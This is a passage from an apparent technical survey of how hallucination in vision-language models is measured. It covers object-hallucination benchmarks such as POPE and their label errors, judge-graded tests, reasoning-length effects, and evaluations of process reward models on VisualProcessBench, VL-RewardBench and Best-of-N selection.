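Both versions also ignore wrong colours, wrong numbers such as a misread radius, and wrong relations between real objects. They would miss the imaginary hole in the cylinder too, because a hole isn't on MSCOCO's list. AMBER does test for attribute and relation hallucinations, but only through yes-or-no questions.

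Matching words to objects causes further errors. AMBER's program can treat the colour "orange" as a fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. These errors inflate the hallucination score, but the limited list causes real hallucinations to be missed, so the final score could be too high or too low.

OpenCHAIR uses a language model to extend the measure to an open vocabulary. However, Yan and colleagues found that its scores correlated less with human judgments (0.68) than scores from AMBER's captioning test did (0.88). This doesn't show that a fixed list of objects is better, because the two tests differ in more than vocabulary. Both are also limited to checking whether objects exist, while the human judges counted every kind of false statement.

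### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues responded to CHAIR's sensitivity to length by removing the caption. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), asks questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. It comes in three variants, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

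- The random variant draws them by chance from the objects that annotators did not mark in the image.
- The popular variant takes the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The adversarial variant takes the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, such as a mouse when the picture shows a keyboard.

The last two test for error patterns that Li's group had measured in captions. For four VLMs, on average 42% to 55% of the objects hallucinated in an image's caption were among the ten most frequent objects in MSCOCO.

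POPE's main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). A useless model that always answers "yes" still gets an F1 of 67%, because its precision is 50% and its recall is 100%. In 2023, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" almost every time and scored 66.7%. Papers therefore often report the share of "yes" answers as well.

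F1 also mixes hallucinations with omissions, which greatly affects how models rank. The score falls both when a model confirms an absent object (a hallucination) and when it denies a real one (an omission).

### Wrong labels in POPE

In 2025, Neuhaus and Hein published corrected labels for POPE as *RePOPE*. Two people re-examined all 500 images and agreed on a label for each question. Of the questions that POPE had labeled "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no".

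The wrong "yes" labels mostly involved similar objects, such as a scooter marked as a motorcycle or parsley marked as broccoli. A VLM gained a point for mistaking the parsley for broccoli and lost one for getting it right. The wrong "no" labels tended to involve objects that are hard to see, such as a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Neuhaus and Hein then evaluated 17 openly available models with both sets of labels, dropping the ambiguous questions from the corrected set. Each count below is out of 1,500 questions and is an average over the three variants with the original labels.

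| Model | Absent objects accepted | Present objects denied | F1 rank, original labels | F1 rank, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 217 | 98 | 1st | 10th |
| Ovis2-4B | 86 | 206 | 3rd | 1st |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 64 | 254 | 12th | 2nd |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 40 | 305 | 14th | 4th |

The model that ranked first under the original labels reported more than five times as many absent objects as PaliGemma2-3B, which ranked 14th. PaliGemma2-3B lost its points by denying objects that were labelled as present, but many of those objects were not in the images. Correcting the labels reduced its count of wrongly denied objects from 305 to 117.

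The changes in rank exaggerate the differences in score. The top 12 models were within 1.4 points of each other under the original labels, so small corrections could reorder them. The number of absent objects a model accepts as present is a better measure of hallucination alone. It is also less sensitive to the label errors, and rankings based on it stayed fairly stable.

On the random variant, bad labels had hidden about half of most models' false acceptances. Correcting the labels raised the count from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B. Neuhaus and Hein suspect that this variant's questions about absent objects are saturated. Even with corrected labels, many models answer more than 90% of the questions across the whole benchmark correctly, both for present objects and for absent ones. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has a similar design but more difficult absent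 objects.

*SpecLook* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that answers some questions after a single view of the image and sends the rest on for further processing. On POPE, 234 of the single-view answers were originally marked wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and another 41 were excluded as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. Roughly three quarters of the apparent errors therefore came from the benchmark. With the corrected labels, 98.0% of the single-view answers were right.

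The adversarial variant can still show differences between methods. *SpecLook* led a rival method on it by 1.3 points with the original labels. Correcting the labels increased the lead to 1.6 points with one of the two VLMs tested and 1.8 with the other. But a one-point gain on the original POPE is weak evidence of less hallucination unless it remains after the labels are corrected.

### Open answers and judge models

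People rarely ask questions like "Is there a chair?" about images. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, which tests a VLM on free-form answers and uses a judge model to grade how badly each one hallucinates. This kind of test can cover wrong attributes, relations and explanations as well as wrong objects, but the scores depend on the judge.

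The paper reports that its model improved on other models by 60% on MMHal-Bench. The improvement is in the grades the judge assigns, so it doesn't mean the model made 60% fewer false statements.

Yan and colleagues tested how far such grades and the other common benchmarks can be trusted. They ran 20 versions of nine open VLMs twice with different random seeds, then again with reworded questions. People also checked a sample of the answers against the images. The table gives the correlation between the models' original scores and their scores under each condition, where 1 means perfect agreement. GAVIE also uses a grading judge, and HQH is the group's own benchmark.

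| Test | Task | Repeated run | Reworded | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, questions | yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, captions | description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | open answer, graded | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | open answer, graded | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HQH | open answer, checked | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

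The two tests that use a judge to grade answers were the least repeatable. On GAVIE, one model came second in one run and outside the top five in the other. Some of this variation may come from the VLMs' answers, since AMBER's captioning scores, which don't involve a judge, also shifted. The graded tests also agreed poorly with people, which more runs alone wouldn't fix.

The low figures for rewording in the yes-or-no tests have a different cause. Yan's group reworded each question as a negative one, which reversed the correct answer. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to only 2.1% of the new questions. This shows a strong bias towards "no", but a model might also fail because it handles negation badly, which is not a visual problem. The models in the audit are also old, so the 0.36 figure may not apply to current ones.

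In HQH, the judge first decides whether the main answer matches the reference answer, then counts any further claims that contradict the image. It doesn't have to choose a grade, and its agreement with people was much higher. The same group designed both the audit and the benchmark that did best in it, so an independent check would be useful. Still, the design seems sound, because matching an answer to a reference is easier than deciding how severe a hallucination is.

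Counting the extra claims can also change which model ranks better. In 2024 results, the Chinese model GLM-4V-9B got the main answer wrong in 32.1% of cases, slightly less often than OpenAI's GPT-4o at 33.0%. When false additional claims also counted, 42.2% of GLM-4V-9B's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 37.0% of GPT-4o's.

### Paired and altered images

A VLM may also answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. If it is shown a map and asked whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, it can answer from memory. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) designed *HallusionBench* to expose this. It has 346 images, 181 of which experts edited by hand, for instance by flipping them, masking parts or changing printed characters. The 1,129 yes-or-no questions repeat across versions of an image, and the edits change some of the right answers.

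The benchmark reports three kinds of accuracy. The first counts every answer separately. Figure accuracy gives credit only if the model correctly answers every question about an image, which tests whether its answers are consistent. Question-pair accuracy gives credit only if the model correctly answers the same question for every version of the image.

When the right answer to a question is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the edited version, a model that relies on memory gives the same answer both times. It gets one of the two answers right but receives no credit for the pair. In 2023, GPT-4V had the highest question-pair accuracy, at 31.42%, and the other 14 models stayed below 16%.

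Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge only whether each answer agreed with the known "yes" or "no". Its verdicts varied between runs even with the randomness setting at zero, so the team averaged three runs. The results were close to human grading.

A VLM can get a HallusionBench question wrong without hallucinating. Some questions involve geometry, charts or sequences of video frames, where the model can read the image correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. HallusionBench compares the answers within each pair to try to separate "language hallucination", a conclusion reached without the image, from "visual illusion", a misreading of it. This classification is an inference from the pattern of yes and no answers, since the test doesn't check what the model said about the image.

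The *CounterCount* results showed that altered images are still hard even for recent models that do well on ordinary ones. Current models' scores can therefore differ far more on altered images than on POPE.

### Hallucination in reasoning chains

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, which gives them more chances to describe the image wrongly. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the VLM from which all eight were trained, on five benchmarks of visual perception, including MMHal-Bench. All eight did worse than the original, at both model sizes tested. On four of the benchmarks, scores fell less for models trained only by reinforcement learning than for those first trained to imitate written reasoning.

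That comparison can't tell whether the longer chains or the training caused the loss. To test length itself, Liu's group varied it within five reasoning models in three ways. They limited the number of tokens, made the model continue by adding the word "Wait", or adjusted its internal activations. For the third method, they calculated the average difference between activations in long and short chains, and then added a multiple of it:

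new activation = old activation + α × (long-chain average − short-chain average)

Values of α from −0.15 to 0.15 made the chains shorter or longer. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so the difference between long and short chains may encode difficulty as well as length. The group reports a similar pattern with all three methods, which makes this weakness less worrying.

Accuracy generally rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. Mathematical questions benefited from longer chains, while MMHal-Bench results peaked at short or moderate lengths. Removing the content of the reasoning lowered performance on both kinds of task. Some reasoning therefore helps a model see correctly, but too much does harm. The plotted results cover up to about 300 tokens for perception and 600 for reasoning, so they give little evidence about chains of many thousands of tokens.

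Liu and colleagues point to attention as the explanation. The reasoning models gave less attention to visual tokens than the original model did, and lengthening a chain reduced it further. In one example, a model correctly confirmed a grey wall after normal reasoning, but when the group made it reason for longer, its attention moved from the image to the instruction. Tian and colleagues gave the same explanation. Both groups measured performance mostly by counting correct answers, and attention maps alone don't prove what caused an error.

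To measure the balance, Liu's group built RH-Bench from existing datasets, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. Multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong. For open perception questions, GPT-4o grades the response from 0 to 6 against the correct answer, and anything below 3 counts as a hallucination. Some of the results were:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Tokens per perception answer | Reasoning accuracy | RH-AUC |
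|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean-R1-3B | reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 131 | 45.6% | 0.53 |
| R1-OneVision-7B | imitation, then reinforcement | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | imitation, then reinforcement | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 0.52 |
| Ocean-R1-7B | reinforcement learning | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 0.63 |

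Of the six 7B models in the study, the two with the longest perception answers had the lowest perception accuracy. They were also the only two trained by imitation first, so the table can't separate the effect of length from the effect of training. The group acknowledges that its conclusions about training are observational and that all its models derive from Qwen2.5-VL.

RH-AUC, the last column, summarises how reasoning and perception change together as chains get longer. At each length, the group measures reasoning performance R and perception performance H, and rescales both to run from 0 to 1. It sorts the points by R and adds up the area under the curve:

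RH-AUC = Σ (R₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − R₍ᵢ₎) × (H₍ᵢ₊₁₎ + H₍ᵢ₎) / 2

Suppose a model has the rescaled points (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The area is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. This is higher than the 0.5 it would be if perception fell in a straight line as reasoning improved, because perception stays good until reasoning is near its best.

An RH-AUC of 0.5 can describe either a steady trade-off between reasoning and perception or no trade-off, because the area is the same whether perception falls or rises in a straight line as reasoning improves. The rescaling also seems to remove information about how good a model is overall. For example, Ocean-R1-3B has a slightly higher RH-AUC than ThinkLite-VL-7B, although it is less accurate on both kinds of question. RH-AUC therefore can't replace a hallucination rate, and it is best read alongside the two accuracies.

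RH-Bench also doesn't check most of the reasoning chain. For multiple-choice questions, it checks only the selected option. For open questions, GPT-4o compares the response with a reference answer that needn't mention every object in the reasoning. Finding the false statements in a chain requires someone to check each step against the image, as human annotators did for VisualProcessBench, which tests reward models. HQH comes closer to this by counting extra false claims, but it does so in short answers and explanations, not in long chains of reasoning.

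## Tests of whether reward models find the wrong step

The most direct way to test a PRM is to run it on solutions in which people have marked every step and compare its scores with their marks. For questions about images, the main test of this kind is VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues published with VisualPRM. It needs no policy model, so it takes little compute to run and tests every scorer on the same mistakes. In other tests, a scorer has to spot a planted misreading, choose the better of two answers or pick the best of many. A scorer that does well on one kind of test can do badly on another.

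### What VisualProcessBench contains

VisualProcessBench has 2,866 solutions with 26,950 steps, an average of 9.4 per solution. The questions come from five existing benchmarks. Of these questions, 1,026 come from MathVerse, 712 from MathVision, 570 from DynaMath and 291 from WeMath, which are all mathematics benchmarks. The other 267 come from MMMU, which covers a wider range of university subjects. About 91% of the test is therefore mathematics, and none of the five benchmarks tests open-ended description of photographs.

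Four VLMs from 2024 wrote the solutions: GPT-4o (870), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (865), QvQ-72B-Preview (825) and InternVL2.5-78B (306). The paper's text also lists Gemini 2.0 Flash as a source, but the other four account for all 2,866 solutions, and *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the same breakdown. The test therefore measures how well a scorer finds mistakes made by models that their developers have long since replaced.

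The annotators all had at least some university education. They saw the image, the question, the known answer and the steps, and could skip questions they didn't understand. Wang's group reviewed about 10% of each batch and sent back any batch with errors. The annotators labeled about 690 steps per person per day, or one every 40 seconds or so in an eight-hour day. That is fast for competition geometry, so some labels are probably wrong.

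Each step is labeled positive (correct), negative (incorrect) or neutral. Neutral steps contain no reasoning or new information, such as an opening sentence that only announces an analysis. The scores exclude the 2,674 neutral steps, which leaves 16,585 positive steps and 7,691 negative ones.

The annotators judged each step on its own merits, including steps after a mistake. One problem is to find the largest sum of two numbers made from the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The solution uses 54 and 32, although 52 and 43 give 95. The annotators marked that choice as incorrect, the addition 54 + 32 = 86 as correct, and the final answer of 86 as incorrect. Monte Carlo labeling would probably mark the addition as incorrect too, because few continuations from it would reach 95. A PRM that had learned its Monte Carlo labels perfectly would therefore still lose points on this test.

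The labels also don't record why a step is wrong. For *Grounding the Score* (2026), a different group, Wang and colleagues, had a model sort all the incorrect steps into five categories: misread images, faulty logic, miscalculations, false knowledge and missing detail. People then corrected part of its output. The standard score doesn't use these categories, so a PRM can score higher without catching more hallucinations.

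### Why the score averages two classes

A scorer that approved everything would be right on 68% of the scored steps, so the benchmark uses macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. The F1 score for a class is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A scorer that approves every step accepts all 16,585 correct steps and all 7,691 incorrect ones. Its F1 is 81.2% for correct steps (33,170 / 40,861) and 0 for incorrect steps, for an average of 40.6. A scorer that tossed a coin for each step would average about 48.3, slightly less than the 50.0 that the VisualPRM paper lists for random guessing.

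InternVL2.5-8B, prompted to check each step, scored 48.0, with 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones. These scores and the step counts imply that it rejected about 14% of the incorrect steps and about 13% of the correct ones, so its rejections barely depended on whether a step was wrong. Wang's group read the judgments of several open models and found the same tendency to comment favourably and approve most steps.

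The training data can give a PRM a similar bias. About 10% of the steps in VisualPRM400K are incorrect, compared with 32% of the scored steps in VisualProcessBench, so a PRM trained on VisualPRM400K learns an error rate that is too low for the benchmark.

### Results on VisualProcessBench

The table combines results from Wang's group, Ong and colleagues, and the VRPRM paper. VRPRM is a reward model that writes a short analysis before it judges. The rows for tossing a coin and for approving every step are calculated from the step counts.

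| Scorer | Kind | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every step | | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | prompted VLM | 43.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | prompted VLM | 48.0 |
| Coin toss | | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | prompted VLM | 51.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | prompted VLM | 52.6 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | trained PRM | 58.6 |
| GPT-4o | prompted VLM | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | prompted VLM | 60.5 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-3B | trained PRM | 61.9 |
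| VisualPRM, 8B | trained PRM | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | prompted VLM | 62.3 |
| VRPRM, 8B | trained PRM | 69.2 |

Training on labelled steps helps small models, which otherwise do about as well as chance. With it, they matched the large general models of 2024, and VRPRM scored higher. Even a model that scores 69.2 misses many mistakes. A model that caught 60% of the incorrect steps and wrongly rejected 20% of the correct ones would score about 70.

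Differences of a point or two mean little, because the papers use different rules for how high a PRM's probability must be for a step to count as correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) tries many thresholds for each model and keeps the one with the highest F1, which it describes as the benchmark's protocol. Ong's group counted a step as correct if "+" was more probable than "−". Prompted VLMs are at a disadvantage against a PRM whose threshold has been tuned, because they state a verdict directly and have no threshold to adjust. GPT-4o also had to check its own solutions in 30% of cases.

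*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* also proposes a remedy for overconfident approval. Its model, BetaPRM, predicts a second number κ for each step alongside the usual probability μ. A high κ means that the probability is reliable. The step's score is then

score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A step with μ = 0.8 scores 0.75 if κ is 15 but only 0.70 if κ is 3, so an approval counts for less when it is less certain.

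The newest result comes from *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026). Its BayesianPRM scored 62.23, compared with 60.83 for BetaPRM and 59.79 for a standard PRM trained on the same data. These figures don't belong in the table above because the paper describes its overall score as a micro-F1 over all steps. Strictly, a micro-F1 over two classes equals accuracy, and approving every step would score 68.3. The paper may be using the term loosely, but if it isn't, all three PRMs did worse than approving every step.

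### Planted misreadings

Ong's group built PerceptionProcessBench to test separately whether PRMs catch misread images. It is the set of 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered image descriptions on which their 7B PRM scored 70.3. The correct descriptions come from PuzzleVQA, a collection of abstract visual puzzles generated from templates, so the true contents of each image are known. The group asked GPT-4.1 to make small, plausible changes to them, because larger ones would have been too easy to spot. GPT-4.1 also reworded the descriptions so that they didn't all follow the same template.

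Half of the descriptions are correct, so a scorer that accepts them all gets an F1 of 66.7 on the correct descriptions and 0 on the incorrect ones, an average of 33.3. Both of the group's PRMs got exactly this average when trained without perception labels.

The test also reversed the order of the group's two PRMs:

| | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| VisualProcessBench | 61.9 | 58.6 |
| PerceptionProcessBench | 66.8 | 70.3 |
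| PerceptionProcessBench, before PRM training | 46.8 | 56.3 |

Ong and colleagues conclude that smaller PRMs can match or beat larger ones at detecting errors. That holds for the mostly mathematical steps of VisualProcessBench, but the larger model was better at detecting a false statement about an image, which matters more for hallucination. The 3B model's lead on VisualProcessBench may be partly due to the fixed threshold, since a model that scores steps too high can lose points even if it ranks them well.

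*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a related test for errors that don't change the final answer. The benchmark inserts one error into a sound solution but keeps the final answer correct. The error may be a misread image, a logical fallacy or a minor slip such as a wrong unit. A judge model then has to prefer the error-free version. The yes-or-no version of the cylinder problem, in which the imaginary hole doesn't change the answer, would fit this test well.

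Both tests share the weakness of other planted errors, and real misreadings often come with several further steps that build on them.

### ViLBench and the choice between step scores and whole-answer scores

*VILBENCH* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers by the accuracy of the answers they scored highest, without using step labels. The group prompted seven VLMs to score each step of GPT-4o's candidate answers from 1 to 5. Each VLM acted as a PRM when all its step scores were used, and as an ORM when only the last one was.

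The ORM setting was ahead on four of the five benchmarks, but by an average of only 0.3 points. The PRM setting was ahead by 1.7 points on the fifth, RealWorldQA, whose questions are about everyday scenes. Work on text would suggest the opposite pattern, since the four benchmarks where the ORM setting was ahead are mainly mathematics and formal reasoning. On the two benchmarks where the group tried intermediate settings, averaging the last two or four step scores worked best, though averaging the last two improved on the ORM setting by only about half a point.

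How well a VLM answered questions was almost unrelated to how well it worked as a PRM. GPT-4o was the best of the seven VLMs at answering but did poorly as a scorer, which Tu's group attributes to its tendency to overrate answers.

The result most relevant to hallucination comes from MathVerse, where some questions depend mainly on the text and others mainly on the figure. The accuracies are averages over the seven scorers.

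| | Mostly text | Mostly figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's single answer | 58.9% | 51.0% |
| Selected by an ORM | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Selected by a PRM | 62.0% | 48.9% |

Selection improved accuracy when the difficulty was in the text and reduced it when the difficulty was in the figure. The scorers clearly failed to identify the candidates that had read the figure correctly, but the losses don't prove that they chose worse than chance. The single answer they were compared against came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and randomly sampled candidates can be less accurate than that answer. The scorers were general VLMs with no training as reward models, so a PRM trained on perception labels might do better.

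ViLBench contains 600 questions from the five benchmarks. Tu and colleagues chose questions on which six open VLMs had done better as PRMs than as ORMs, so the selection explains part of the PRM advantage on ViLBench. That advantage was 3.0 points when GPT-4o wrote the answers, as it had in the earlier comparison, and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0 points for three other policy models.

The group also trained a 3B PRM on 73,600 scored steps. The answers it selected on ViLBench had an average accuracy of 31.5%, compared with 30.2% for the same VLM before training and 30.6% for URSA's PRM. The untrained 7B model from the same family reached 28.9%, another case where the larger scorer did worse.

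### Choosing the less hallucinated answer

VL-RewardBench gives a scorer two complete answers and checks whether it gives a higher score to the one people judged better. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the benchmark's 1,247 pairs down into 749 on hallucination, 317 on reasoning and 181 general ones. VL-RewardBench therefore tests hallucination more directly than VisualProcessBench does, but it can't show whether a scorer can locate the false statement.

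*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares many scorers on it, including its own, VL-MDR. For each question, VL-MDR selects the three most relevant of 21 quality criteria and weights its scores accordingly.

| Scorer | Hallucination | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.8% | 54.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46.7% | 63.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
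| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70.7% | 60.8% | 66.3% |
| Skywork-VL-Reward | 79.8% | 60.9% | 73.0% |
| VL-MDR | 75.2% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the 21.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B can't come from random mistakes. Something about the hallucinated answers, perhaps their greater detail, seems to have led it to choose them. The last two rows show that models with similar overall scores can differ widely by category. Skywork-VL-Reward and VL-MDR are 0.1 points apart over all pairs, but Skywork is almost five points better on hallucination and eight points worse on reasoning.

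Some of these scores may be inflated. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set for reward models. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V were right on 80% of the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it. They had no advantage on the remaining pairs. RLAIF-V is one of the seven sources of VL-MDR's training data.

### Detection scores and usefulness

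People build PRMs to improve answers, so the value of a detection test depends on whether scorers that do better on it also improve answers more. The VisualPRM paper offers some evidence that they do. It had different scorers choose among eight answers from InternVL2.5-8B and measured average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks. Without selection, accuracy was 32.8%.

| Scorer | VisualProcessBench | Accuracy after selection |
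|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, prompted | 48.0 | 33.2% |
| InternVL2.5-78B, prompted | 52.6 | 34.2% |
| PRM with advantage labels | 55.0 | 37.4% |
| PRM trained up to the first error | 61.6 | 40.6% |
| VisualPRM | 62.0 | 41.1% |

The order is the same in both columns, but VisualPRM's accuracy in the last row depends on averaging its step scores. Using only the highest step score lowered accuracy to 35.9%, because most solutions open with a harmless step that scores close to 1. The detection score was 62.0 in either case.

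Results from Ong's group fit the pattern less well. Their 3B PRM beat their 7B PRM by 3.3 points on VisualProcessBench, but the 7B PRM selected slightly better answers, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, for all four policy models on which the group compared the two. The 3B PRM and VisualPRM score almost the same on VisualProcessBench. But in the group's own runs on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, the 3B PRM raised accuracy by 0.8 to 3.8 points, while VisualPRM lowered it by one to two points. Those runs used prompts that ask for an image description before the reasoning. The 3B PRM was trained on that format, so the comparison favours it.

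Experiments that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 show how a model's accuracy on VL-RewardBench can fail to predict its accuracy in Best-of-N selection. Li and colleagues cite the benchmark designers' finding of a correlation above 0.9 between the two for judge models that write out their assessment, with selection tested on a harder version of MMMU.

### A tie that hid a difference in judging hallucination

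The scorers in Li and colleagues' study rate whole answers, so what they found applies to PRMs only by analogy. Each scorer is a very small addition to an existing VLM. Qwen3-VL reads the image, the prompt and the answer, with all its weights frozen. At one intermediate layer, the scorer averages the internal vectors of the answer's tokens into a single vector h, and the reward is

s = w · h

Training changes only w, which in the smallest version has 2,048 numbers. The group took captions from the web and altered them automatically, for instance by changing a red fence to a blue one. For each true caption with score s⁺ and altered caption with score s⁻, the training objective is

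loss = −log σ(0.1 × (s⁺ − s⁻))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the true caption's score rises above that of the altered one. No person has to label anything, and the edited captions mostly have the same length and style as the originals. The largest version, built on a 32B model, was right on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o.

To find out what can be inferred from such a scorer's benchmark score, the group trained two scorers on different subsets of the same altered captions. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, to measure how much each alteration lowered the match. They trained one scorer on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest, 15,000 pairs each.

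On Multimodal RewardBench, another collection of answer pairs, the first scored 59.7% and the second 60.3% on the five categories that the group considers informative. On the 749 hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, the first was right 72.0% of the time and the second 78.4%. This gap of 6.4 points is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 317 reasoning pairs, the first did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%, but this gap is less certain because there are fewer pairs.

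A benchmark revealed the difference, but only because it reports hallucination separately. The reason for the difference is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a text, and in 43% of all the pairs the alteration comes after that, so CLIP doesn't detect it. The two scorers may therefore differ partly because they learned from errors at different positions in the text, rather than because one set of errors was easier to see.

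The safety and bias pairs, one of the categories the group left out, can give misleading scores because they mostly reward a preference for short answers. The 2B scorer, which tended to favour short answers, was right on 99.8% of them. The 8B scorer had the same kind of training but tended to favour long answers, and it was right on 18.7%.

### A better selector with lower benchmark scores

Li's group then used their scorers to choose among 16 captions that the 2B or 8B version of Qwen3-VL had written for each image. The scorers trained on altered captions did not reduce hallucination. By the per-caption version of CHAIR, an average of 37.1% of captions from greedy decoding mentioned an absent object, compared with 39.7% of those selected by the 8B scorer. A perfect selector would have reached about 8%, so better captions were usually available.

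The scorers had learned to recognise planted errors, but they couldn't tell which of 16 unaltered captions was the most truthful. When the group added altered copies to the candidates, every scorer ranked an original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. PRMs could have the same gap, which is a reason for caution about PerceptionProcessBench and other tests with planted errors.

To fix this, the group trained the scorer on the policy model's real mistakes. They sampled answers from Qwen3-VL, marked them right or wrong with automatic checks (CHAIR for captions), and paired right with wrong answers to the same prompt. After training on 3,462 such pairs, the scorer selected captions with a CHAIR rate 5.1 points lower than those from greedy decoding (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). When the group left one of the two sets of caption prompts out of training, the rate on that set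 still fell by 4.1 points.

On VL-RewardBench, the same scorer had an overall accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the scorer it replaced. Accuracy on the hallucination pairs fell from 76.9% to 68.9%, even though the new scorer had reduced hallucination. About 70% of its training pairs were questions with checkable answers, which may explain part of the loss. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results show a slight gain on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, from 53.3% to about 54%. In a version built on the 4B model, retraining the existing scorer raised overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 68.0% to 69.0%, so better selection does not always come with lower benchmark scores.

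The reduction in hallucination has also been shown only on CHAIR, which was used to make the training labels and covers only a fixed list of objects. The scorer could have learned to prefer captions that mention fewer of those objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the captions are more factual in general or equally informative, and they suggest testing with a measure such as POPE.

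They also trained the 2B policy model on pairs of its own answers using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable and the other less so. The share of captions mentioning an object absent from the image fell from 44.6% to 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8B scorer trained on altered captions, and to 41.4% with automatically checked pairs. But randomly chosen pairs also lowered it, to 41.2%. The scorer's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which by itself lowers this measure. The share of mentioned objects that were absent fell most with the checked pairs, from 8.3% to 7.3%, compared with 8.2% for random pairs.

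## Choosing among complete answers to visual reasoning problems

In Best-of-N, a PRM selects one of several complete answers. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematics problems and puzzles with figures. They report how often the selected final answer is right, but not how many false statements about the image it contains.

### From step scores to an answer score

Besides the mean and the minimum, researchers have tried the maximum as a rule for combining step scores. Suppose a policy model writes three answers to the cylinder problem, each with three steps: reading the figure, setting up the calculation and working it out. Answer A makes an arithmetic slip at the end. Answer B is right, but its unusual wording earns only moderate scores. Answer C invents the hole in its second step. With made-up scores, each rule selects a different answer:

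| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Mean | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, arithmetic slip | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.40 | **0.75** | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| B, correct | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | **0.65** | 0.70 |
| C, imaginary hole | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.15 | **0.98** |

Scoring an answer by its lowest step score seems the natural rule for hallucination, because one false statement is enough to make the answer wrong. The mean dilutes the effect of that statement's low score. If one step scores 0.10 and the others 0.95, the mean is 0.67 for a three-step answer but 0.88 for a 12-step one.

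In practice, taking the mean of the step scores has worked slightly better than taking the minimum. When Wang and colleagues switched from the mean to the minimum with VisualPRM, average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 40.4%, and the maximum did much worse. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found the same order with a different scorer in *GM-PRM*. The minimum depends on a single score, so a sound answer can be eliminated if one correct step wrongly gets a low score. The minimum might do better than the mean with a PRM that makes fewer of these errors.

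### Selecting from eight answers with VisualPRM

Wang's group tested VisualPRM on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The other two were MMMU and LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning. Each policy model wrote eight step-by-step answers per question, with enough randomness to make them differ, and VisualPRM selected the one with the highest mean score.

| Policy model | Single answer | Selected from eight | Gain in points |
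|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 |
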